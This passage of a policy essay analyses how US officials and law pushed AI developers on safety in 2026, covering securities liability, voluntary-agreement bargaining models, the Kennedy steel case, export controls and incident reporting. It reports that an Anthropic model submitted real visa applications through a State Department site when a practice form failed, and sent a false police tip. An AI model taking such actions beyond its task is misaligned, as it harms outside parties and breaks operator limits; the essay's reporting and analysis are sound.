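OpenAI therefore has a body with explicit power to stop a release, which the White House accord did not create. The attorneys general obtained it without any AI-specific statute because OpenAI needed their cooperation then.

If OpenAI ignored these terms, either attorney general could sue, relying on the agreement and on the nonprofit's duty to its charitable purposes. No court imposed the terms, and customers generally cannot enforce them. A breach would be easy to prove if OpenAI moved the committee out of the nonprofit, but much harder if the committee approved a dangerous model, because the terms let it halt a release without clearly defining when it must. The committee's members are also directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, so the independence of the veto depends on theirs.

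This route is open only where a charity controls the developer or its assets. Anthropic, by contrast, is a Delaware public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a public purpose. Delaware requires such companies to report periodically on how they have served that purpose. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, noted that Anthropic's disclosures describe effort rather than results. Members of the public cannot sue over the directors' duty to balance these interests, and shareholders can do so only if they hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, $2 million worth if that is less.

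### What a false statement to investors can cost

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if the document contains a false statement of material fact or omits a fact needed to keep it from misleading them. They don't have to show that the company knew about the falsehood or omission. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can escape liability by proving that they investigated with reasonable care, but the company has no such defence.

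Suppose an AI developer sells 500 million shares at $100 each and says in its prospectus that outside experts test every model before release. A newspaper then reveals that the experts did not test the last two models, and the shares fall to $80. The company proves that $12 of the fall came from a general slump in technology stocks. Investors who still hold the shares could claim the other $8 per share, or $4 billion in total.

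Investors have won large settlements over safety statements. After an explosion killed 29 people at Massey Energy's Upper Big Branch coal mine in 2010, shareholders alleged that the company had misled them about its safety record and commitment to safety. A court let the case proceed, and it settled for $265 million. Google's parent, Alphabet, later agreed to pay $350 million to settle claims that it had concealed a flaw that exposed users' data. An appeals court had held in that case that a company can mislead investors by presenting a risk as hypothetical after it has occurred.

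Neither case arose from a public share offering. Investors who bought on the open market must prove that the company intended to mislead them or was reckless. People who buy shares privately, as OpenAI's investors have, generally face the same burden. A developer therefore has the most to lose from a careless safety claim when it offers shares to the public. In October 2026 OpenAI was preparing to list its shares, according to The Free Press Journal.

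Anthropic filed its public registration statement on 26 October. Of its 335 pages, 93 describe risks (CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). The filing by SpaceX, which owns xAI, has about 38 pages on risks. Anthropic also says it has strict guardrails and trusted-access programmes designed to block misuse, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. The founders wrote that they started the company largely to help the world "realize AI’s benefits and avoid its dangers", as quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

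The company qualifies these claims heavily. It says that deciding whether a model is safe to release is a judgement call and that it cannot guarantee its safeguards will be adequate, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* quotes the filing's warning that the company may not discover some capabilities until after release. The company also names recent cybersecurity incidents as examples of what can go wrong, which helps protect it from the accusation that Alphabet faced.

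Investors could still sue over a specific false claim, such as a statement that evaluators had access they never received. They would find it hard to complain that a model turned out to be dangerous, because Anthropic had told them it might.

The filing also shows which commitments Anthropic was prepared to repeat to investors. thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads it as standing by the promise to embed evaluators but making any slowdown conditional on the rest of the industry. He also thinks Anthropic plays down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. An offering document is an awkward place to promise to sacrifice revenue, since potential shareholders may not welcome it. But if a company tells the public that it will pause and tells investors that it won't, a regulator can compare the two statements.

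Securities law protects people who buy shares, and their interests may conflict with safety. If a company discloses that it has stopped testing for a danger because the tests delay its releases, it has not misled investors, and some may welcome the decision.

### The incentive to promise less

Liability for broken promises gives companies a reason to make fewer of them. Chakravorti reported that Anthropic warned investors in its filing that its public statements about AI risk "may be used against us in litigation". A company worried about that risk may replace clear promises with vague ones.

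A developer might expect a promise of outside testing before every release to bring in $60 million in extra sales. If it sees a 10% chance of someday breaking the promise, at a legal cost of $1 billion, the expected cost is $100 million, so it is better off saying something vague. These invented numbers illustrate a real incentive, which is strongest for measurable promises that outsiders can check.

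Candour about failures carries a similar risk. A good incident report sets out what failed and when the company knew. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that this could be just as valuable to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. In July 2026 an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic detected this in late September and told the police in early October, and the police criticized the company for taking about two months. A company that expects every such disclosure to become evidence may investigate less thoroughly or write less down.

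Vagueness doesn't protect a company completely, since the FTC can look at the overall impression its statements give. Section 5 also prohibits unfair practices, even by a company that promised nothing. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh. In 2015 a federal appeals court let the FTC use this power against the hotel group Wyndham over poor data security. An AI agent that exposes customers' data might meet the same test. But unfairness is usually harder to prove than a broken promise, so a clear promise still adds to a company's legal risk.

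A safe harbour, a rule that limits liability for companies that meet certain conditions, could reduce the penalty for candour. American aviation has one for pilots, who can usually avoid a penalty for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days to a confidential system run by NASA. It doesn't cover accidents or crimes. For AI, a regulator could offer lower penalties to a developer that reports a breach promptly, preserves the evidence and fixes the problem. If this cut the legal cost in the example from $1 billion to $400 million, the expected cost would fall to $40 million, and the precise promise would be worth making again.

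The protection has to be partial, because a developer that faced no penalty could break its promise, report the breach and carry on. Congress has also been wary of protecting companies when they first sell shares. It excluded initial public offerings from its safe harbour for forward-looking statements, which shields many forecasts that come with meaningful warnings. Regulators can offer leniency in their own cases, but they usually cannot stop private investors or injured people from suing.

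A safe harbour also does nothing about a company that promises very little, but a minimum content requirement would. If every developer had to state which dangers it tests for, who checks the results and what it will do if a model fails, a company could not reduce its liability by leaving those subjects out. Under general law, the FTC can write such requirements into a consent order, and a large customer can put them in a contract. But an order against OpenAI would not bind Google, so a minimum for the whole industry would probably need a statute.

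## When a threat from an official without a veto is believed

A court case or consent order can take years. Officials who want a company to act sooner often threaten legislation or sanctions if voluntary action falls short. They usually cannot block a model's release, so the company has to judge whether the threatened measures will come and how much they would hurt.

### What a background threat is worth

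Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, set out the basic bargain using a model of pollution control. A regulator offers a company a voluntary agreement. If the two sides fail to agree, the legislature may or may not pass a law. The company compares a certain cost now with an uncertain cost later, and accepts only if:

> Voluntary cost ≤ probability of legislation × cost under legislation

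Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law on AI testing would cost a developer 100. If the developer thinks the law has a 30% chance of passing, it will accept voluntary measures that cost up to 30. If its estimate falls to 10%, it will accept only measures that cost up to 10, even though the law would be just as expensive.

The developer would accept a cost of at most 30, and it may end up paying less. The official also has to compare the agreement with waiting for a law. If the law would produce safety benefits worth 200, waiting is worth 0.3 × 200, or 60. Under the law, benefits of 60 would cost the developer 30. If the developer can choose its own methods, it might produce them for 20. Any agreement that costs the developer between 20 and 30 would then leave both sides at least as well off as waiting.

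For a single company, Segerson and Miceli found that an agreement that benefits both sides always exists. The more likely a law is, the stronger the agreement generally is, and if a law is likely enough, the agreement can provide the ideal level of protection. Their later article, *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998), adds that an agreement can leave the environment better or worse off than legislation would, depending partly on who has more bargaining power.

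Even a 10% chance of legislation can lead a company to sign an agreement, but only one that requires little of it. A signed agreement is therefore poor evidence that the threat behind it was strong. *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) suggests that governments may turn to voluntary agreements as weak tools when political opposition rules out a tax.

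How likely a bill is to pass depends heavily on how many people can block it. The political scientist George Tsebelis defined a veto player in *Veto Players* (2002) as a person or group whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. He argued that policy is harder to change when there are more veto players and their preferences are further apart. An American AI bill normally needs the agreement of the House, the Senate and the president. If each independently had a 70% chance of agreeing, the bill would pass about a third of the time. The need for all three to agree would also make the law hard to repeal.

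Companies can also lobby to reduce the probability of legislation. In *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats*, Glachant (2003) treats this probability as the outcome of a lobbying contest between polluters and environmentalists. If the developer in the example could cut the probability from 0.3 to 0.1 by spending 5 on lobbying, it would then accept voluntary measures costing at most 10. Its total cost would be at most 15, half of what it might otherwise have paid. In Glachant's model, an agreement that makes society better off still emerges despite the lobbying, and it is more efficient than the pollution limit the legislature would have imposed.

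### When several companies face the same threat

A law would usually apply to the whole industry, so every company benefits if voluntary action prevents it, including companies that did nothing. Segerson and Miceli found that this temptation to free-ride makes an agreement less likely.

Suppose a bill has a 0.3 probability of becoming law and would cost each of five developers 100, so each has an expected cost of 30. The government will drop the bill if the industry takes voluntary measures that cost 75 in total, or 15 each if all five split the cost equally. But if four developers would go ahead without the fifth, the fifth can pay nothing and still avoid the law.

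The agreement can survive with fewer companies. Three of the five could share the work at 25 each, which is still less than 30. If one of them left, the other two would face 37.5 each and would prefer to risk the law. Each of the three therefore has a reason to stay, while the remaining two companies free-ride. Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, similarly find that when an industry faces an emissions tax, a subgroup of companies has an incentive to take part despite the free-riding. Their 2003 version cites a warning from the European Environment Agency that free-riding could endanger a whole agreement.

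Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the 2026 White House accord. If the accord helped to prevent a law, they would benefit without being bound by the accord. An official could reduce this problem by giving benefits, such as faster government purchasing, only to companies that sign and comply. A threat to the whole industry works better if the official says in advance how many companies must take part before she will withdraw it.

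### Keeping the promise afterwards

The threat that persuades companies to sign may disappear once they have signed. *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Héritier and Eckert, 2008) examines environmental self-regulation in two European industries. The "shadow of hierarchy" is the possibility that government will step in if an industry does not regulate itself. The study found that the threat of legislation had prompted the industries to regulate themselves, but that the threat was weak once they had pre-empted the legislation. How well each industry then performed depended on its market incentives.

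A company that has already signed therefore faces a different calculation. It will keep a promise if:

> Cost of keeping it < d × (R + qL + tS)

Here *d* is the chance that outsiders see a breach, and *R* is the company's loss from publicity. The expected legal loss is *qL*, where *q* is the chance of a successful legal case and *L* is the loss from one. The expected loss from an official sanction is *tS*, where *t* is the chance that officials impose it and *S* is the loss if they do.

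Suppose, again with invented numbers, that keeping the promise costs 50, *R* is 20, *qL* is 30 and *tS* is 40. A breach that outsiders see would cost the company 90 in all. If they would see it half the time, the expected cost is 0.5 × 90, or 45, which is less than 50, so the company breaks its promise. If they would see it 60% of the time, the expected cost rises to 54, and the company keeps it.

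The expected sanction of 40 might come from a penalty of 100 that the company thinks officials are 40% likely to impose. If officials let a few breaches pass and the company lowers its estimate to 10%, the expected sanction falls to 10, and the total the company expects to lose if caught falls to 60. The company would then break its promise even if outsiders were 80% likely to notice, because 0.8 × 60 is 48, less than the 50 needed to deter it. Better monitoring can make up for some lost credibility, but here outsiders would have to notice more than five breaches in six.

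The formula treats the three losses as separate, but they often reinforce one another. An official's accusation generates publicity, and a lawsuit can uncover documents that justify a sanction. The formula also leaves out delay. A penalty that arrives seven years later, as Facebook's did, may matter little to an executive who expects to have left by then.

### Why a company might believe the official

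An official who has made a threat may prefer not to carry it out. An investigation takes staff time, the company may sue, and the official's colleagues may depend on the company's products. A company that knows this will believe the threat only if backing down would be worse for the official than carrying it out.

Fearon (1994), in *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes*, analysed the same problem between states. In his model, each leader in a public crisis repeatedly decides whether to concede, raise the stakes or go to war. Conceding brings an audience cost, which grows as the confrontation continues. A leader who is not prepared to fight therefore has a reason to give way early, so one who keeps escalating in public is more likely to be serious.

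Suppose carrying out a threat against a developer would harm an official by 30 points on some scale. If she made the threat in a private meeting, backing down might harm her by only 10, so the developer has little reason to believe her. If she made it on television and named a deadline, backing down might harm her by 40, so she would do better to carry out the threat. But publicity can also make it harder for the company to give way, because its executives would be backing down in public too.

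Clear examples of audience costs in real crises since 1945 are rare. Leaders tend to avoid threats that would commit them to act, and voters often care more about the policy than about whether a leader was consistent. An official who threatens to restrict a popular AI product might gain support by backing down. The audience that matters most to her may be the other companies she regulates, since they will take her next threat less seriously if she backs down.

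Officials can also commit themselves by starting work on a rule. Álvarez Ugarte (2026), in *Ruling by bullying*, classifies official pressure by how public and formal it is, from private remarks to hearings, requests for information and draft rules. He argues that companies can reasonably infer more commitment when an official has taken formal action towards a rule, partly because a draft bill takes effort to write and partly because it leaves fewer steps between the threat and a law.

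Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, made the best-known case for governing by threat. He argued that when an industry is changing quickly and the facts are unclear, a formal rule may lock in a bad guess for years, so an agency may do better to warn companies about conduct that worries it. The argument is much weaker in a settled industry. Frontier AI is close to the case Wu had in mind, since its capabilities can change within months.

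In *"Agency Threats" and the Rule of Law*, Brito (2014) replied that Wu offered a false choice between making a rule and doing nothing. An agency that does not know the facts can investigate, hold workshops or publish a formal inquiry. If it knows too little to write a good rule, it may also know too little to make a good threat, and companies that obey a mistaken threat bear real costs. Brito also worried that companies cannot plan when officials can make demands without published limits.

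Wu and Brito also disagreed about whether officials can take threats back. Wu thought they usually could, which would make mistakes less harmful. Brito doubted it, because officials might want to protect their reputations. Wu's argument also has a problem, because a company has less reason to believe a threat that an official can easily withdraw. An official can make herself more believable by committing in public, but she then gives up some of the flexibility that made the threat attractive.

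A threat can also lose force over time. In the late 1980s, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took a flexible, largely informal approach to computerised medical devices, and the weak standards that resulted were hard to change later. A deadline for either making a rule or dropping the matter would help prevent this.

The official also needs the means to carry out the threat. In 2004 Michael Powell, who chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), told internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including the freedom to use applications of one's choice. No rule required them to. The following year the FCC investigated Madison River, a small telephone company accused of blocking internet calls. Within a month the company settled for $15,000 without admitting wrongdoing.

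Brito doubts that Madison River had broken the law, but fighting the case would probably have cost it far more than $15,000. Comcast, a much larger company, fought when the FCC ruled against it in 2008 for interfering with file-sharing. By then the FCC had turned Powell's principles into a policy statement. In 2010 a federal appeals court threw out the ruling because the FCC had not shown that it had authority over Comcast's internet service.

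A small company may give in to a threat that would fail in court, because fighting the case would hurt it even if it won. The largest AI developers, like Comcast, can afford to challenge an official's powers in court, and if the official lost once, every later threat based on those powers would be weaker.

### Why relief matters as much as the threat

Thomas Schelling, an economist who wrote about nuclear deterrence, pointed out that a threat to punish someone for taking another step works only if they are also assured that they won't be punished if they stop. Companies facing an official's threat need the same assurance. If the investigation will continue whatever they do, they have little reason to comply.

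The basic bargain assumed that an agreement would remove the threat of legislation completely. If some risk remains, the company will pay only for the reduction:

> Voluntary cost ≤ (probability without the agreement − probability with it) × cost under legislation

If legislation would cost the company 100, an agreement that cuts the probability of legislation from 0.3 to zero is worth 30 to the company. If the agreement cuts the probability only to 0.2, it is worth 10. The official can raise that to 20 either by strengthening the threat, so that the probability without an agreement is 0.4, or by strengthening the assurance, so that the probability with one is 0.1.

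An official who cannot deliver relief from a law has less to bargain with, however much companies fear her. A company might accept slightly more than this suggests if its voluntary work also prepares it for the law. For example, a developer that has already built a testing team will find a testing law cheaper to follow.

American officials often cannot guarantee companies much. A president can ask Congress not to pass a bill but cannot promise that it won't, and he has no authority over state attorneys general. About two weeks after OpenAI signed the White House accord, the FTC sent it a formal demand for documents and eight states sued it. Those actions concerned other conduct, so they did not break any promise in the accord, but they showed companies that signing would not protect them from other officials.

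Safety officials also have to be careful about what they promise. Brito describes Maxfield & Oberton, which sold small magnetic balls as desk toys. In 2010 the Consumer Product Safety Commission objected to the age label, and the company changed the label, added warnings and cooperated in a voluntary recall. Two years later the commission pressed shops to stop selling the magnets altogether, and the company closed. Brito presents this as an example of the damage threats can do, and other companies could reasonably have concluded that cooperating had given the company little protection. But children had suffered intestinal blockages after swallowing the magnets, and a safety agency should not promise to overlook a continuing danger.

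The safest assurance is therefore narrow. An official might promise to end one specific restriction if a developer completes a named test by a certain date and fixes any problems the test reveals. The official could still act on a new danger, and the developer would know what it would get for cooperating.

### What can replace a veto

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation that favours stronger regulation of technology companies, describes premarket approval as the source of the FDA's power over drug companies. A company cannot market a new drug until the agency approves it. AI has only scattered equivalents, such as FedRAMP, a security certification required for cloud services that hold US government data but not for services sold to other customers.

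Officials without a general veto can use several partial substitutes.

| Substitute | What it can block | What it cannot block |
|---|---|---|
| Government contracts | Sales to the government | Release to other customers |
| Access to information | Concealment, if officials can demand records, or the developer's use of classified threat briefings, if officials can withhold them | A release whose dangers are already known |
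| Export licences | Transfers of controlled chips, software or model weights to foreigners | Purely domestic use |
| Auditors | A clean audit report, and any contract that depends on one | Release, unless the developer has agreed to wait for the report |
| Board committees | Release, if the company's rules give the committee that power | A release that the committee approves |

Threatening to withhold contracts puts strong pressure on a company when the government is a very large customer. Brito notes that the FDA has sometimes advised government purchasers not to deal with a drug company until it resolved the problems in a warning letter. The federal government buys more prescription drugs than anyone else in the country, so these companies had little choice but to comply. A large AI developer can more easily do without government sales, and an agency that uses its model every day may not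 want to lose access to it.

Access to information raises *d*, the chance that outsiders see a breach, though it does not stop anything directly. The AI Now Institute points out that Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC conduct broad studies of an industry without a specific law enforcement purpose, and these can include nonpublic information. An official could also offer information as a reward, such as intelligence about hackers trying to steal a developer's models.

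Export licences are probably the closest substitute for a veto over some releases. If a developer needs a licence to give foreign users access to a model and cannot reliably separate them from domestic users, refusing the licence could delay the whole launch. But the official needs legal authority over the particular item or transfer. Export law exists to protect national security and foreign policy, so it would be hard to use against a model that mainly endangered, say, children within the country.

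Auditors and board committees have much more influence when someone else's decision depends on theirs. An auditor who reports a serious flaw cannot stop a release, but if a government department buys only models that have passed an audit, the developer can lose a contract because of the report. An insurer or a large business customer could also require models to pass an audit.

A new committee does not always constrain a company. Tsebelis showed that a new veto player makes no difference if its preferences fall within the range of those who already have to agree. A committee of company directors who want the same launch date as the chief executive might approve everything he would have approved without them. OpenAI's safety committee has the power to halt a release, but that power will matter only if its members sometimes want to use it.

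### Kennedy and the steel companies

In April 1962 President John F. Kennedy forced the largest American steel companies to withdraw a price increase in about three days, although he had no power to set steel prices. This is one of the clearest cases of an official without a veto getting what he demanded.

Kennedy's administration had encouraged the steelworkers' union to accept a modest contract so that prices could stay stable, and the union agreed. On 10 April, shortly after the main companies had settled, US Steel's chairman, Roger Blough, went to the White House and handed Kennedy a statement announcing a price rise of $6 a ton, about 3.5%. Most of the other big producers matched it the next day. The companies had made no formal promise to hold prices down, but Kennedy believed they had understood the purpose of the wage deal, and he felt betrayed.

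At a press conference on 11 April, Kennedy accused "a tiny handful of steel executives" of putting private power and profit above their public responsibility. The Justice Department then began an antitrust investigation, and FBI agents woke reporters before dawn to ask about remarks by the president of Bethlehem Steel. At the same time, the Defense Department moved to buy from companies that had not raised their prices, and gave one of them, Lukens Steel, an order for submarine armour plate. Congressional committees planned hearings, and aides considered emergency legislation.

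Kennedy could lawfully do only some of what the companies might have feared. Wartime price controls had ended in 1953, and new ones would have needed Congress. In 1952 the Supreme Court had ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize the steel mills without authority from Congress. The Justice Department could investigate whether the companies had colluded, but a company that raises its own price without colluding does not break antitrust law. The government could also choose cheaper suppliers within its purchasing rules.

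Kennedy's threat met the conditions for being believed fairly well. He had attacked the companies on national television, so backing down would have humiliated him. His antitrust and purchasing powers were real, if limited, and his administration had already begun to use them. The companies could end the confrontation simply by restoring the old price. When US Steel withdrew its price rise, it mentioned the day's competitive developments and the removal of an obstacle to good relations with the government. A few days later, Kennedy said his administration bore no ill will towards the industry.

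It is hard to say how much the threats achieved, because US Steel and Bethlehem also faced competition. On 13 April Inland Steel, a smaller, efficient producer in the Midwest, announced that it would not raise its prices. Kaiser Steel also kept its prices unchanged. Customers could now buy from a cheaper rival, at a time when demand was weak and imports were a growing concern. Bethlehem withdrew its increase that afternoon, and US Steel followed within hours. Officials had been telephoning executives they knew at Inland, so the government may have influenced Inland's decision, but the company also had commercial reasons for it.

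Kennedy's threat stopped a general price rise for a few days, but it did not give him lasting control over prices. In April 1963 steel companies raised the prices of selected products, and this time he did not fight them.

AI safety promises would be harder to enforce in the same way. Everyone could see the price of steel, whereas a skipped test may stay hidden. The steel companies could undo their decision by issuing new price lists, but a developer cannot recall model weights once people have downloaded them. Inland's decision not to raise prices made it harder for US Steel to charge more, because customers would leave. But if an AI developer holds back a dangerous model, its rivals may win the customers it could have served, which can make their own releases more profitable.

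## How the US government pressed AI developers in 2026

Like Kennedy, Donald Trump pressed companies without having a general power to block their plans. His administration had scrapped a Biden-era rule that made AI developers share safety test results with the government, and it opposed new regulation. But during 2026 it still asked developers to open their models to testing, fix flaws and report incidents. No AI-specific federal statute required any of this, so the year is a fairly good test of what officials can get without one.

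### A review that companies could decline

In April Anthropic revealed that its Mythos model was extremely good at finding weaknesses in computer networks. In May the Commerce Department announced new agreements with several leading developers for its Center for AI Standards and Innovation to test their models before release. The White House also drew up an executive order that would have extended the testing arrangement.

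*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the order collapsed. The White House invited the heads of five AI companies to a signing ceremony on 21 May, then called it off about three hours before it began, when some executives were already flying to Washington. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned Trump that morning and reportedly passed on a fear in the industry that voluntary review would become a licensing system. Trump told reporters that he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.

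The order was mild. According to a leaked draft, a developer could ask the government whether its model was powerful enough to qualify for review, based on a classified benchmark run by the National Security Agency (NSA). The developer could then give officials and "trusted partners" access during a 90-day review window before the public release, so that they could find and patch vulnerabilities. The draft stated that it did not authorise any mandatory licence, and most of its other provisions dealt with the government's own cyber defences.

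Trump signed a revised version in early June as Executive Order 14409. It cut the window to 30 days, which Sacks called "a game changer" because developers could now take part without delaying their releases, according to Insurance Journal (2026). In the previous section's bargaining model, companies that face only a weak threat accept only agreements that place a light burden on them. The revision roughly fits that model because it reduced the burden on developers.

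The shorter window also meant the testing centre would have fewer models to review at once. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a policy group, who observed that developers had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, the centre might have had all six under review at once with a 90-day window, but would have had about two with a 30-day window, with a third of the time for each.

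In other parts of the order, the administration asked for cooperation that companies had their own reasons to want. In July it set up a group in which developers and essential services, such as banks and hospitals, share information about vulnerabilities that AI systems find (Insurance Journal, *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says*, 2026). It also created a clearinghouse for these vulnerabilities, Gold Eagle, which the Treasury helps manage, according to *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

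The framework for reviewing models was due on 1 August. The White House had a framework that month but did not publish it, so outsiders could not tell what developers had agreed to or whether they were doing it.

### Export controls on Anthropic

In June the administration took the much stronger step of placing export controls on Anthropic's newest models. Amazon had reported a way to jailbreak them, according to Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation*. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and also develops competing models.

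Requiring a licence to serve foreigners can come close to banning release for a developer with customers around the world. The Commerce Department usually imposes such controls under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, and it can impose them by letter on a single company, without first publishing a rule.

In mid-June, Anthropic was still negotiating with officials over whether they could lift the controls (Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy*). The government eventually gave Anthropic's model what Axios calls a "nod" before its wide release.

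Anthropic and the government had no agreed measure of how serious a jailbreak must be to justify intervention. One person familiar with the dispute told Axios that a common standard might have made the export controls unnecessary. Without one, Anthropic could hardly have known in advance which test result would trigger the controls, and officials had no published standard for deciding whether a fix was good enough. Axios does not describe the controls as a response to a broken promise. The government was reacting to a flaw, and it might have reacted the same way if Anthropic had never published a safety framework.

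### Neither approved nor disapproved

OpenAI negotiated with the government before widely releasing its next model, GPT-5.6. The administration described its review process as voluntary, but Anthropic's experience was recent, and Axios concluded that AI companies needed to keep the government happy. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the talks "a very productive process" and said both sides would learn from their first attempt.

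The White House then said that it had neither approved nor disapproved OpenAI's decision to release the model. Officials had some influence over the release but could deny responsibility if it went badly, while OpenAI could still tell customers that it had consulted the government. The public learned little about whether the talks had changed the model, its safeguards or only its launch date. The episode is decent evidence that a company will talk to officials before a release, but it does very little to show that the talks made the model safer.

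### An obligation without a penalty

On 8 October Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted visa applications through the department's public website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a form. Hoefer recounts that when the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted that instead. It sent one application in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them and said the model had not compromised its systems.

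Trump had created the Super Intelligence Force four days earlier to coordinate policy on AI, which his administration calls "super intelligence". After Anthropic's disclosure, the force declared that AI companies must report such incidents and repair the damage. It described this as a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step, but named no penalty or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan (2026), in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the directive a "rare effort" by the administration to exert more power over the companies.

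The force's leaders also warned that late notification and inadequate fixes "will not be tolerated" (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs the force. Another leader, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the FTC and was already investigating several developers. The force could not fine companies itself, but they had some reason to think that one of the force's members might find a way to fine them.

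The White House's AI task force held its first formal meeting on 15 October and adopted a charter, which gave it 120 days, or until February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability" (Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, agreed to design a reporting process for developers. Clayton and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, were to run a working group on the White House accord. According to a White House account that Stan cites, the task force did not discuss new laws or rules at the meeting.

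The next day three agencies, including the NSA, published voluntary practices for handling incidents during the training and testing of AI agents. They define a control incident as one in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that compromise the limits its operator has set. An incident counts even if it affects no one outside the developer. The definition excludes cases where an agent misbehaves mainly because an attacker has tricked it. Hoefer thinks the visa applications look very much like a control incident.

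The practices also cover near misses, events that could foreseeably have become incidents. Under them, developers should keep tamper-resistant logs, find the root cause and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. The practices set a fairly clear standard, but adoption is optional. The force's demand was supposedly compulsory, but it did not define an incident or set a reporting deadline.

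Clayton said on television on 17 October that Americans wanted the government to be "the cop on the beat". He had told Anthropic to help the organisations its models had affected, patch their systems and prevent a repeat. But according to MeriTalk (2026), he presented the visa case as a reason the force was considering mandatory reporting. If officials were still considering it, the obligation they had announced eight days earlier was not yet legally binding.

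### From warnings to incentives

On 4 November Michael promised that the force would publish a list of the laws that already apply to AI developers "in the next week or two" (Reuters' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*). The next day the Justice Department announced its own AI task force, which would coordinate criminal and civil cases under existing law and advise on legislation that promotes AI "without burdensome regulation" (National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*).

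The Super Intelligence Force was more conciliatory when it met on 12 November. Michael reported progress on national standards for reporting incidents, and the group discussed how banks, energy companies and other critical services could disclose attacks without fear of legal consequences (CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*).

Accounts differ on who would benefit from the liability relief proposed by the White House task force. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, relaying Bloomberg, says the task force urged agencies to limit liability for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious incidents, and describes this as a shift from threats to incentives. Geller, in *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks*, describes relief for organisations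 whose defences an AI attack has overwhelmed. Relief for victims would help attacks come to light without excusing the developer whose agent was responsible, whereas relief for developers would weaken the threat the task force had made a month earlier, though it might also make them more candid. Geller quotes the task force referring to organisations that recently had "reasonable protections in place", which sounds more like victims.

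Even voluntary reporting depends partly on Congress. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which was due to expire in December, gives companies some legal protection when they exchange information about threats. Constantin (2026), in *Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting*, warned that without the act, companies' lawyers could in effect veto what they share.

On 3 December the Justice Department issued guidance on how prosecutors should judge the compliance programmes of companies that build or use AI. It emphasises continuous monitoring, independent testing and limits on what automated systems may do, according to STL.News' *DOJ AI Compliance Guidance Targets Corporate Risk* (2026). The guidance creates no new offence, but prosecutors already consider compliance when deciding whether to charge a company, so a developer under investigation could benefit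 from having kept its controls working. The same day, the accord's signatories agreed to hire their external auditors by the end of the month.

### What moved the companies

| Episode | What officials wanted | What backed the request | What the companies did |
|---|---|---|---|
| June order | Access to new models before release | Mostly goodwill | Worked with officials on the framework |
| Anthropic's models | Apparently, a fix for a jailbreak | Export controls | Negotiated, and got a nod before wide release |
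| GPT-5.6 | Talks before wide release | Anthropic's example | OpenAI held the talks, then released the model |
| Visa applications | Prompt reports and repairs | Unnamed consequences | Anthropic had already reported |
| Accord | An external auditor for each company | A public promise and continued meetings | Agreed to a deadline |

The export controls are the clearest case of coercive pressure. Anthropic had a strong commercial reason to settle, and OpenAI could see what might happen to a developer that didn't satisfy the government. If that is why OpenAI negotiated, the controls influenced both companies. But OpenAI may also have wanted good relations with officials for other reasons, or found their testing useful. Altman said that "you really want to be confident in your safety claims", because the world would otherwise become uncomfortable very fast. He may have been worried about customers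 and the public as well as the White House.

The force's demand cannot explain why Anthropic disclosed the visa applications, because the disclosure came first. Anthropic may have expected the State Department to find out anyway, or thought it should tell the department. It was also about to offer shares to the public and filed its registration statement later that month. Leaving out a known incident could have exposed it to lawsuits from investors. Anthropic said the activity had already stopped by the time of the demand, but the demand may have affected how quickly it helped the organisations involved, and may affect what other developers report in future.

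Developers' stated safety goals seem to have had little influence on the first three episodes. Officials were worried about what the models could do, regardless of what their developers had promised. The accord included a promise of controls to stop models from entering other systems in unintended ways, but Anthropic signed it at least four weeks after its model sent the last visa application.

The auditor deadline is the best evidence that a stated objective is useful. The companies had publicly promised to use external auditors, and officials then got them to agree on a date. Clayton had said that the government must make sure the companies acted on the accord's commitments. Without the accord, he would have had to start by persuading each company that it needed an auditor. Still, hiring an auditor costs far less than holding back a model, and the wording let each company choose its own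 auditor.

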